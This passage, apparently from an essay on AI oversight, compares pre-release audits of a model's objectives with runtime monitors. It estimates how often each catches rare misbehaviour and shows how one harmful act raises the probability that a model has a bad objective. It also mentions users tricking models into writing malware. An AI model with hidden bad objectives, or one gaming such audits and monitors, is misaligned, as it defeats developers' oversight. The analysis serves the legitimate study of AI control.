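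An audit can miss rare misbehaviour that a monitor would have repeated chances to catch. If a bad model misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations, an audit of 2,100 conversations has an 88 percent chance of including at least one instance. If it misbehaves once in 100,000, the chance is 2 percent. The audit then has to rely on conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, on the training data or on the model's internals, and the evidence that reading internals works is still mixed. A monitor on a service that handles a million conversations a day would have about ten chances a day to catch the same behaviour, though false alarms would greatly outnumber real cases unless the monitor was extremely accurate.

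Auditing a model's objectives is also the wrong check for harm that doesn't come from a lasting trait of the model. A user may trick a well-behaved model into writing malware, or the model may misread an instruction. Discarding the model wouldn't help much, because its replacement would probably make similar mistakes. A monitor can catch these acts one by one.

Harmful actions caught by a monitor can also be evidence that the model has a bad objective. Suppose half of all bad models do something clearly harmful in their first week of use, and one good model in 200 does so by mistake. If a model that passed the audit does something clearly harmful in its first week, the chance that it has a bad objective rises from 0.4 percent to about 30 percent. That is higher than the chance for a model the audit flagged, so the developer has at least as much reason to withdraw the model and look for the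 cause as if the audit had flagged it before release.
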